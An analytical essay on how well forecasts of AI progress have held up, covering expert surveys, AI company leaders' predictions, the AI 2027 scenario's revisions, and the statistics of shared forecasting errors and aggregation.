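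Disagreement among future panelists pulls the expected share towards the middle. Even when rapid progress is unlikely, some panelists will probably call progress rapid, so the share tends to overstate the probability. The share tends to understate the probability of a very likely scenario. An analyst who scored the 23% as a probability could therefore mistake an effect of the reporting for bias in the experts.

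LEAP's organisers later avoided most of this problem when they asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Panelists estimated the probability that *more than half* of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. A few dissenters would not affect that outcome. Their answers are still forecasts of people's opinions, but they are closer to forecasts of the event.

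### Milestones that have come due

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also predict when AI will reach specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The 2016 survey included 32 of these milestones. When Alexander checked the predictions about seven years later, six had been too early and six too late, which suggests no bias in either direction. The predicted date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right.

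In 2022 a mostly new group of researchers predicted when AI would reach the same milestones, and did much worse. When Alexander checked in 2023, AI had reached nine of them, all earlier than the researchers expected. But the earliest date they gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late yet, which makes the count less damning than it looks.

How early the nine milestones arrived is better evidence. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Well-calibrated forecasters should see about three such surprises among 32 milestones. But the surprises were not independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine milestones.

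AI had already reached three more milestones when the survey opened. For instance, an AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the researchers put this milestone in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved, so the question must mean something harder. That cannot explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached, because it appeared about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those milestones to take between four and ten years.

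The 2022 group also had trouble telling easy milestones from hard ones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so. Moving all their dates forward by a few years would have reduced their directional bias but left their predicted order unchanged.

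The researchers' forecast about mathematics has since proved much further off. In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after the researchers answered. The Clay Mathematics Institute's waiting period may excuse LEAP's panelists, but it does not excuse these researchers, because the milestone questions ask what is feasible for a leading laboratory.

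About nine months later, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, so they were off by less. Part of the difference probably comes from LEAP's looser question, which also counts substantial help from AI, and nine more months of AI progress may explain some of the rest.

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. For that gap to be right, AI would have needed to be able to write a bestseller in 2006. The miss shows that researchers were wrong about the order of milestones, but a single striking miss, especially one picked from a long list after the event, can't establish that their forecasts generally lean in one direction.

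### What changing answers can reveal

Repeated forecasts can expose some errors before anyone knows the outcome, because the direction of a rational forecaster's revisions should not be predictable. Someone who says 30% today but expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that the *size* of revisions is informative too. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p × (1 − p), which is also the Brier score that a forecaster expects to get. It is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster,

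expected squared movement = expected fall in uncertainty

To prove this, let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's. Because revisions are unpredictable, the average of q over everything that might happen is p. The average of (q − p)² is therefore the average of q² minus p². The fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) − (q − q²), which has the same average because q averages p.

The coin game illustrates the rule. A forecaster gives two heads a probability of 0.25, then moves to 0 if the first toss is tails or 0.5 if it is heads. The squared movement is 0.0625 either way. Uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and becomes 0 after tails or 0.25 after heads, which averages 0.125, so it also falls by 0.0625 on average. After heads, uncertainty rises even though the forecaster has updated correctly, so a single sequence of forecasts cannot prove an error in updating.

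Someone whose forecasts are 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 has a squared movement of 0.04 at each step, for a total of 0.12, while their uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.25. They have changed their mind a great deal and ended up less certain. The news may have been contradictory enough to justify this. But if many people's forecasts on many unrelated questions move this much without becoming more certain, some of the movement is noise or overreaction.

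Random answers would produce this pattern. Suppose a person's real opinion stays at 0.4, but in each survey they answer 0.3 or 0.5 with equal chance. Their squared movement averages 0.02 from one survey to the next, and their uncertainty does not fall. A rational forecaster who starts at 0.3 can expect a total squared movement of only 0.21 by the time the outcome is known. The person answering randomly would, on average, exceed that after eleven revisions.

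Directional bias is harder to detect with this test. Someone who always says 5% shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass however wrong they are. Their error becomes visible only when new evidence repeatedly moves their estimate in one direction, or when the event happens.

### Why a moving date can be rational

The rule applies to probabilities, but the best-known results of the AI Impacts surveys are dates, which can move predictably for good reasons. Alexander looked for a pattern in the milestone forecasts like the old joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change and the six-year shift that would have kept it the same distance from the present.

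That is not necessarily a mistake. If a milestone has a 6.7% chance of happening in any given year, the 50% date is always ten years away until it happens, and a rational forecaster would move that date back by a year every year. But the forecaster's probability that it happens *by 2032* falls a little with each year of waiting and jumps to 100% if the milestone arrives, and these changes average out to zero. To test forecasters on drifting dates, an analyst would have to include the milestones that were reached as well as those that weren't.

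The surveys' headline dates have not moved steadily in one direction either. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Of 18 milestones from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Of the 32 milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier. The average shift across those 32 was only one year earlier, much less than the shifts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor.

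Mostly different people answered each survey, which makes it harder to interpret these shifts as changes of mind. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016, and in 2023 the organisers added four venues. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the 13-year shift probably reflects a real change among AI researchers. It took place in the year that ChatGPT came out, which may have surprised researchers enough to justify a large revision. We can't tell from one shift whether they had underestimated the pace of progress before or overreacted afterwards.

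### The same people, nine months later

LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 suits the test better. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Each person assigned a probability to every level of Silver's scale, so the institute could calculate each person's expected level. For a rational person, the possible rises and falls in this expected level, weighted by their probability, should average to zero.

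The expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. In hindsight, their first answers look somewhat low, especially the superforecasters'. But they had all followed the same nine months of AI news, so the rise is closer to one observation than to 264 independent ones. If their expected levels rise again in the next few surveys, it will become harder to believe that each rise was a response to unexpected news.

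The rule about squared movement also applies to individual changes in expected level, with the variance of a person's forecast as the measure of uncertainty. About 26% of participants moved up or down by more than one point, so the average squared movement was at least 0.26. If these changes were rational, the variance of people's forecasts should have fallen by a similar amount. Someone who puts 25% on level 7, 50% on level 8 and 25% on level 9 has a variance of 0.5, so they would have to lose about half of their uncertainty about 2040 in nine months.

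That seems a lot for a question with 14 years still to run, which suggests some noise, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it. In the later survey, experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. This wide spread combines each person's uncertainty with the differences between people. The institute's individual data would allow a proper comparison.

They would also allow a simpler check for noise. Panelists whose first answers were unusually high or low by chance should tend to move back towards the middle the second time. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%, which could be partly this drift from both ends. It could equally come from experts who started at level 7 and moved up because the news about AI impressed them.

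## Predictions by AI company leaders and scenario writers

Unlike survey respondents, the heads of AI companies choose their own questions and wording. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one of their best-known predictions at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said of a world where AI writes 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

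Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that 2025 might bring the first AI agents that "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies", as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reports. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made a bolder prediction in May 2024. When asked how long it would be until artificial general intelligence, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). The table also lists some predictions that did better or are still open.

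| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk (xAI), May 2024 | Artificial general intelligence "next year" | Not yet by December 2026 |
| Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Disputed |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind), early 2025 | An AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem may be a year and a half away | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution in September 2026 |
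| Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Roughly half of Anthropic's own code after seven months |
| Amodei, same talk | Anthropic's models may reach its danger level "ASL-3" in 2025 | Anthropic moved to ASL-3 in 2025 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open |

ASL-3 is Anthropic's label for models that could, for example, help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. Anthropic decides when to apply the label, so Amodei was partly predicting his own company's decision.

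Altman's prediction is hard to grade because whether AI agents "materially" changed companies' output depends on which companies one looks at. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treats the prediction as a failure, though a developer commented there that the software industry had "genuinely changed". AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that agents for everyday chores had trouble attracting users. But Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September 2025.

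### Why these predictions don't yield a bias term

Yates's formula requires probabilities, which leaders rarely give. Amodei gave one in the same talk, saying he was "70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields, but he put the deadline at two years, three, or "maybe four". Being 75% sure it will happen by March 2027 is a much stronger claim than being 75% sure it will happen by March 2029. The safety nonprofit Redwood Research found that some of Anthropic's phrases about its official forecast of powerful AI suggest a probability above 50% ("we expect"), while others suggest only a substantial chance ("could").

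AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, which in effect treats it as a forecast of 100%. By September 2026, five of its predictions had settled, and one of those had come true. This gives a Brier score of 0.8, the share of misses. In Yates's decomposition, 0.16 of this is the variance of outcomes and 0.64 is squared bias. The other two terms are zero because every forecast is the same, so the score can't show whether the forecasters could tell likely events from unlikely ones. This scoring also treats people who said "may" as if they had been certain.

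Another problem is that the Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than average. Its one correct prediction, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, not a company leader, and its incorrect ones include a 2016 forecast about radiologists. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it would show no successes even if leaders were usually right. Leaders can also be selective about which predictions they mention. Amodei told the think tank's audience that "people like me" had foreseen, five years earlier, AI models that earn billions and help with programming. That may well be true, but he did not list their other predictions.

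Press coverage also tends to omit hedges. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" from Amodei's prediction about essentially all code and stated that AI would be writing all of it within a year. NDTV similarly reported that agents "will" join the workforce.

How close the prediction came depends on what "90% of the code" means. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets it charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. Seven months after the talk, AI was writing about 90% of the lines that a few Anthropic teams added to shared software, but the company-wide figure was more like 50%. Counting single-use scripts would bring it closer to 90%. Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams". The prediction was much further off for professional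 programming as a whole.

### Counting months instead of misses

What one can often measure is how early or late an event was:

timing error = months the event took − months predicted

A positive error means the forecaster expected faster progress than occurred, which is the same direction as a positive bias on questions about progress.

Amodei predicted the 90% milestone in "three to six months", which has a midpoint of 4.5 months. Redwood Research estimated that it would take 9 to 15 months from the date of the talk. By that estimate, the milestone would come 4.5 to 10.5 months after the midpoint of Amodei's range, or about 7.5 months late. This result is provisional because Redwood's estimate was itself a forecast.

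The forecast in Hassabis's remark about a Millennium Prize problem is 18 months. The time from early 2025 to September 2026 is 18 to 20 months, depending on the starting month, so the error is between 0 and +2 months.

If predictions are scored as hits or misses with strict deadlines, Amodei's and Musk's are misses, and Hassabis's may have missed by a few weeks. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, also missed. They said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. This scoring treats errors of two months, seven months and 29 years the same.

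It also ignores the direction of an error. The AI researchers whose median date for solving a famous mathematical problem was about 2054 were some 28 years too late, an error of −28 years. It would count this as a miss, the same as Simon and Newell's predictions, which erred in the opposite direction.

A timing error can't be fully measured until the predicted event happens. If Musk meant the middle of 2025, his error was at least 17 months by December 2026 and is still growing. Averaging only over predicted events that have happened leaves out the predictions that are running latest, which makes leaders look more accurate than they are.

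### Todd's verdict on the leaders

Todd found that company leaders were the main group to expect too much progress over the 18 months to October 2026, though they overestimated it "only a little". Events they placed six months away took roughly six to 18 months, a timing error of 0 to +12 months. Hassabis's remark fits that range and Amodei's claim about code more or less fits it, but Musk's claim does not.

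Todd also says Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The leaders predicted progress in mathematics much more accurately than the superforecasters and most experts did.

It is unclear how to apply Todd's rule to longer forecasts, and the choice greatly affects the result. Anthropic's forecast pointed to powerful AI in about January 2027, 22 months after the forecast was made. If events arrive up to 12 months later than leaders predict, regardless of the forecast's length, powerful AI should arrive between January 2027 and January 2028. If events take up to three times as long as leaders predict, the range extends to September 2030. The rule was also fitted to a period when AI progress was speeding up, which would have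 made early predictions look better.

Amodei's own assessment is more generous. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take "a year or two", though perhaps not in the specific direction of code. A margin of two years is reasonable for a forecast made in 2019, but with that margin almost no claim about the next three to six months could be judged wrong.

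### Salesmanship or inside knowledge

The two usual explanations for the leaders' early dates, commercial incentive and private knowledge of unreleased models, are largely compatible because they account for different things. Private knowledge can explain why leaders give earlier dates than outsiders do, but it is a poor explanation for dates that turn out to be too early, because better information should make a forecast more accurate.

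A leader's prediction might seem early because it refers to what the company has internally, before the public release. But the 90% prediction was still several months too early when Redwood Research graded it on Anthropic's own code, which doesn't depend on a release. A more likely explanation is that inside knowledge was unrepresentative. If a few teams already use AI for nearly everything, a chief executive who hears mostly from them could easily think the rest of the company is a few months behind.

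Redwood Research leans towards incentives as the explanation, at least for Amodei's later claim that the prediction had come true. It points out that he benefits both from seeming to have been right and from progress seeming fast. Amodei also risks embarrassment if he is wrong. He told the think tank that if AI stalled, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me", though that risk is a weak deterrent if most of the money arrives sooner.

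Self-selection is another possible explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, suggested in another Fortune article (2025) that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go to work at AI companies. If so, leaders would be sincere, and would have held the same views before they saw any unreleased model.

Different evidence would point to each cause:

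- If incentive matters, leaders should give earlier dates in public than in confidential forecasts with money at stake, and their dates should creep earlier before a funding round.
- If private knowledge matters, staff who have access to unreleased models but no public role should forecast better than equally informed outsiders, and outsiders who gain access should move towards the leaders' view.
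- If it is selection, people's forecasts should already be early when they apply for the job, and should change little afterwards.

Nobody has published the confidential forecasts, but there is some evidence about the effect of access to inside information. In November 2026 METR, whose evaluators had examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That was faster than well-informed outsiders had thought, so insiders did know something outsiders didn't. One employee's history also fits this explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI in 2022. An employee's private estimate is unlikely to be a sales pitch, but it could have come from colleagues' opinions as easily as from secret results. Setting aside myside bias, access seems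 to explain part of the gap between leaders' and outsiders' forecasts, while incentives or selection are needed to explain the months by which the leaders overshot.

### AI 2027 as a most likely path

Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming in early 2027, then speeds up its own development and far surpasses humans within about a year. The scenario gives many numbers for specific dates, which makes it easier to check than anything the company leaders have said.

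The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains that this median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The authors kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it "would be annoying". The other authors had later medians, so Alexander suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

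The most likely year comes before the median whenever there is a long tail of later possibilities. Suppose someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. A person with these beliefs should think events will probably happen later than in a scenario set in 2027.

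"Most likely" does not quite describe the details, because the authors included some specific events that they thought individually unlikely. Eli Lifland, another author, said in *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), that a story made of the most likely event at each step would be too tame. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the most likely outcome every month is that it doesn't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%.

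In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It measured the pace of events as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65%, but this depends on the weighting. Averaging the figures for the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concerned computing power, gives 75%.

Some predictions were only a few months off but greatly overestimated the pace of change. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, four months late and at a third of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. Revenue exceeded the forecasts. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a forecast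 of $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic's was around $65 billion, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

Todd reports the authors' later estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario reaches full automation of programming about 21 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, this would take 23 months, until March 2027, and at 70% it would take 30 months, until October 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, which the authors did not expect.

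### Later, then earlier again

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland have forecast a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence. The earliest entries are partly reconstructions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
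| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then changed direction and moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" (AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 10 all its authors thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

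These revisions come in runs, with several toward earlier dates, then several toward later dates, then several toward earlier dates again. A forecaster whose next revision is easy to guess from the last one is probably reacting too slowly to each piece of news. The passing of time without the event could justify about one year of the drift in 2025, but Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026.

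In November 2020, Kokotajlo put about 50% on AI reaching a point of no return by 2030. In January 2026, his median forecast for artificial general intelligence was December 2030. The two events are close but not identical, and after a great deal of movement his probability was back near 50%. So much movement with no fall in uncertainty looks like noise, though one person's history isn't enough to establish that.

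Lifland's stated reasons for changing the forecast are more informative. In 2022 Lifland moved it earlier after badly underestimating AI's scores on MATH and MMLU, which is clearly learning from evidence. The mid-2024 change came at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines", which is harder to count as evidence about AI. In July 2025 Lifland moved the forecast two years later, partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model. The corrections were an improvement, but they also mean the previous date was partly the result of error.

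The November 2026 revision was a response to METR's estimate that about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model had given this less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. An error that large calls for a substantial change of view. They discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the new figure, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the rest was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

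It is less clear how large the revision should be. The surviving simulations were a small subset from a model that had just been wrong, for reasons that could not be established. METR's estimate is also imprecise, since its staff would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3, AI's own contribution is only about 1.2, and most of the case for the revision disappears. In February the AI Futures Project had judged this same kind of acceleration to be behind the scenario, and in November it was five months ahead. AI's contribution may have jumped in those nine months, but some of the change could be measurement error.

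Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic had METR redact its most compelling evidence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees the opposite in data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the *AI 2027* scenario assumed AI could complete tasks more than 110 times as long as those it manages in actual research work at the two companies. Naam's comparison leaves out Anthropic for lack of data, and task length is not the same as research speed, so both accounts could be right. Still, the comparison is a reason to expect that the November dates might move later again.

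The November revision was a response to real news, but it was possibly too large. Unlike most statements by company leaders, it included numbers that can be scored. It gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

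## Shared causes of error, and what averaging and correction can remove

By the autumn of 2026, AI's scores in mathematics and programming, and the revenue of the companies that sell it, had exceeded most groups' forecasts. These errors may come mostly from one mistake, misjudging the overall pace of AI progress. All of these quantities grow faster when that pace increases, so anyone who misjudges it is likely to miss on all of them in the same direction. Counting each miss separately therefore exaggerates the evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress.

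### How one error becomes many misses

A forecast can depend heavily on a single number. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, an influential model that estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI and when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson later built a related model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a review in which John Crox, using real data for 2020 to 2025, found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the yearly growth of "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Newer calculations had already moved the median date for artificial general intelligence from 2053 to 2043, and even 2043 now seems late.

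Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute triples every year, the milestone is 6.3 years away. If it grows fivefold every year, the milestone is 4.3 years away. A forecaster who assumes tripling when the true rate is fivefold will therefore be two years too late on this milestone, and about eight months too late on one that needs only ten times today's compute. If the forecaster uses the same growth rate for fifty milestones, that single error could make all the forecasts too late.

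Forecasters can also share an error because they rely on the same data. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in early 2026 partly because METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend than the old version. Everyone who had extended the old trend had therefore predicted progress that was too slow.

Still, the errors do not all have the same cause. Todd underestimated both AI's scores on FrontierMath and its chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem. Todd expected slower progress on FrontierMath, which contributed to both errors. But Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and that mistake affected only the estimate for the prize problem. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 were nearly right about several benchmarks but expected about half the revenue that AI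 companies went on to earn, so forecasters can misjudge revenue without making a similar error about capabilities.

### The effective number of questions

A standard formula from statistics shows how much evidence remains when errors go together. Suppose a forecaster answers n questions, the errors all have the same variance s², and the average correlation between the errors on two questions is r. The variance of the average error is then

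s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, the average over m questions would have a variance of s² / m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, it is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, so the 20 questions measure a forecaster's lean about as precisely as two unrelated questions would.

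| Average correlation between errors | 4 questions | 20 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of questions can never exceed 1/r, however many the organisers write. Adding questions on unrelated subjects helps much more than adding similar ones. If the 20 questions came in four unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, they would count as 6.7 questions instead of 1.9. But a person's bias on an unrelated subject, such as carbon capture, may be unrelated to their bias on AI, so it is weak evidence of how they misjudge AI.

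The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. To estimate r for AI questions, an analyst would need to see how errors move together over many separate periods, and there have been few. Within a single period, a lasting bias and a one-off surprise look the same, because both shift every error in the same direction.

### The four XPT tests again

On all four AI tests in the XPT, the result fell in the fastest quarter of superforecasters' probability distribution. If a calibrated forecaster's errors were independent, this would happen about 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴). If the errors were fully dependent, so that one surprise decided all four, it would happen 25% of the time. If they were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would happen about 5% of the time.

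Full dependence is too strong an assumption here, because it would put every result at the same point in the forecasters' range, whereas the superforecasters' probabilities ran from 2.3% to 20.1%. Independence is also hard to defend, because three of the tests measure general language models and improvements to those models also helped with the Olympiad.

These figures look more precise than they are because they depend on a cut-off that nobody specified in 2022. The fastest quarter is an attractive choice now because all four results lie inside it. If the cut-off were the fastest half, the probability of the same results would be 6.25% under independence and 50% under full dependence. Averaging the four probabilities avoids choosing a cut-off. The chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' is one in 1,000 under independence and almost one in ten under full dependence. For an average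 as low as the domain experts', the chance rises from one in 25 to one in four. So the XPT alone is fairly good evidence of a lean among superforecasters, and weak evidence of one among experts.

### Bad luck or a fault in the forecasters

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail there. The best human forecasters and AI forecasting systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. However, some experts told Alexander that they see no problem with AI forecasting.

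One defense of their position uses the effective number of questions. Suppose a careful forecaster in 2022 thought there was a 10% chance of AI progressing as fast as it did. If that was reasonable given the evidence, the forecaster was unlucky once, and every later miss on a benchmark repeats the same bad luck. Similar reasoning applies to the prize problem. Someone who gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated breakthroughs should expect one to happen, and people will afterwards talk about that one. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics, but these add few independent surprises if they all came from a single improvement in AI's ability to find proofs.

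One possible cause of shared error is habit. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, an essay from a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suggests that people who practise on short-run questions learn that "things will change more slowly than you think". That lesson is useful for predicting next month but may mislead forecasters about the next decade. They may not notice they are applying it, because they know only that their intuitions have worked. The essay adds that they may have adapted to a period of technological stagnation, as startups adapted to low interest rates.

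Updating on evidence leads to the truth only if the truth is among the possibilities a person started with, and hardly anyone had foreseen the rise of large language models. If a forecaster considers slow, medium and fairly fast progress, but not what then happens, weighing those three possibilities more carefully won't help. Forecasters who read the same papers and talk to each other will probably leave out the same possibility, so they would make similar errors even if they were all careful.

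Skilled forecasters do not inevitably lean in one direction. The same essay describes Samotsvety as relatively bullish about transformative change from AI, and the superforecasters in the XPT as more bearish. Both groups have good records, so a panel's lean may depend on which good forecasters the organiser happens to recruit.

Misses in separate years are better evidence of bias than many misses in one year. Suppose all the questions in a given year are fully dependent, so that each year counts as only one test. Then even a hundred results in the fastest quarter of the forecasts would have a 25% chance of happening in a single year. But if forecasters update properly at the end of each year, the next year's errors should be unrelated to the last year's. The chance of landing in the fastest quarter three years in a row is then 0.25³, or about 1.6%, and for four years it is about 0.4%.

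This only works if forecasters had a chance to learn between forecasts. A forecast from 2022 about 2025 and one from 2023 about 2026 can both be too low because AI sped up in 2024, so they shouldn't count as two failures. People who answer only one survey can't show whether they learn. The strongest sign of a fault would be if a group saw its earlier forecasts fail, made new ones, and missed again in the same direction by a similar amount.

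Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in at least three rounds. The last of the XPT's four AI results, the Olympiad gold medal, came in July 2025. Within weeks of it, LEAP's organisers asked their panel about FrontierMath, and most panelists again expected too little. The 5% forecast for a prize problem came after AI had exceeded the FrontierMath forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster had an independent one-in-four chance of doing so badly in each round, all three would go that badly only 1.6% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence for bias, because these rounds are memorable for their misses. Other rounds, such as the 2016 milestone forecasts and AI Digest's survey for 2025, were less one-sided.

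People with very different habits from the forecasters also underestimated progress, which is another reason to doubt that those habits fully explain the error. The AI Futures Project, which already expected very fast progress, found in early 2026 that AI agents' programming skills had improved faster than it had expected over the previous three to five months. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a forecast of METR's time horizon, made in mid-January 2026, that seemed clearly too conservative by early March. A belief that nothing ever changes can't explain either error. The early months of 2026 were probably a real surprise, so superforecasters' errors in that period include some bad luck as well as any bias they already had.

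Overall, a lasting lean towards slow technical progress among superforecasters seems more likely than not, but smaller than their recent errors suggest.

### What averaging removes

The formula for the effective number also applies to people answering the same question. Suppose everyone on a panel has the same expected squared error, and r is now the fraction of that error they share, including any shared directional bias. Averaging n people's answers leaves a fraction (1 + (n − 1)r) / n of the error. If r is 0.5, averaging five people's answers removes 40% of the error, averaging twenty removes about 48%, and averaging any number cannot remove more than half.

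Satopää and colleagues used the BIN model to find out which kinds of error an average removes in practice. They combined forecasts from the Good Judgment Project in several ways and compared the results with the typical individual. For untrained people forecasting a month ahead, a simple average of probabilities improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Lower noise improved the score by 0.07, but more bias and less information worsened it by 0.02. Larger crowds reduced noise slightly further but did not reduce the added bias.

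Noise adds bias on the probability scale by pulling the average forecast towards 50%. Suppose three people put an unlikely event at 1%, 5% and 30%. Their average is 12%, mostly because of the 30% forecast, since nobody can go far enough below 1% to balance it. Converting the forecasts to probits, averaging those, and converting the result back gives 6.7%. Satopää and colleagues found that averaging probits broadly preserved the group's bias and information, and improved accuracy purely by reducing noise. Taking the median also avoids much of the pull towards 50%.

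Averaging helps by removing noise, but most criticism of AI forecasts concerns bias. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking the median of participants' forecasts in the XPT improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. That is more than five times the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups, so scatter between people must have caused a good deal of their error. But the medians did not clearly beat a rule that extended current trends. Taking the median also does not remove an error that nearly all forecasters share, such as expecting AI to fail a test that it then passes.

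More ambitious methods are also designed to recover information. If ten people each have different evidence that an event is unlikely, the right combined forecast may be lower than any of their individual forecasts. For this reason, a Bayesian aggregator that Satopää and colleagues tested usually moves the group's average further from 50%. It reduced bias and noise and increased information, and about half of its gain came from reducing noise. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, also improved all three and were the best of the methods at combining information.

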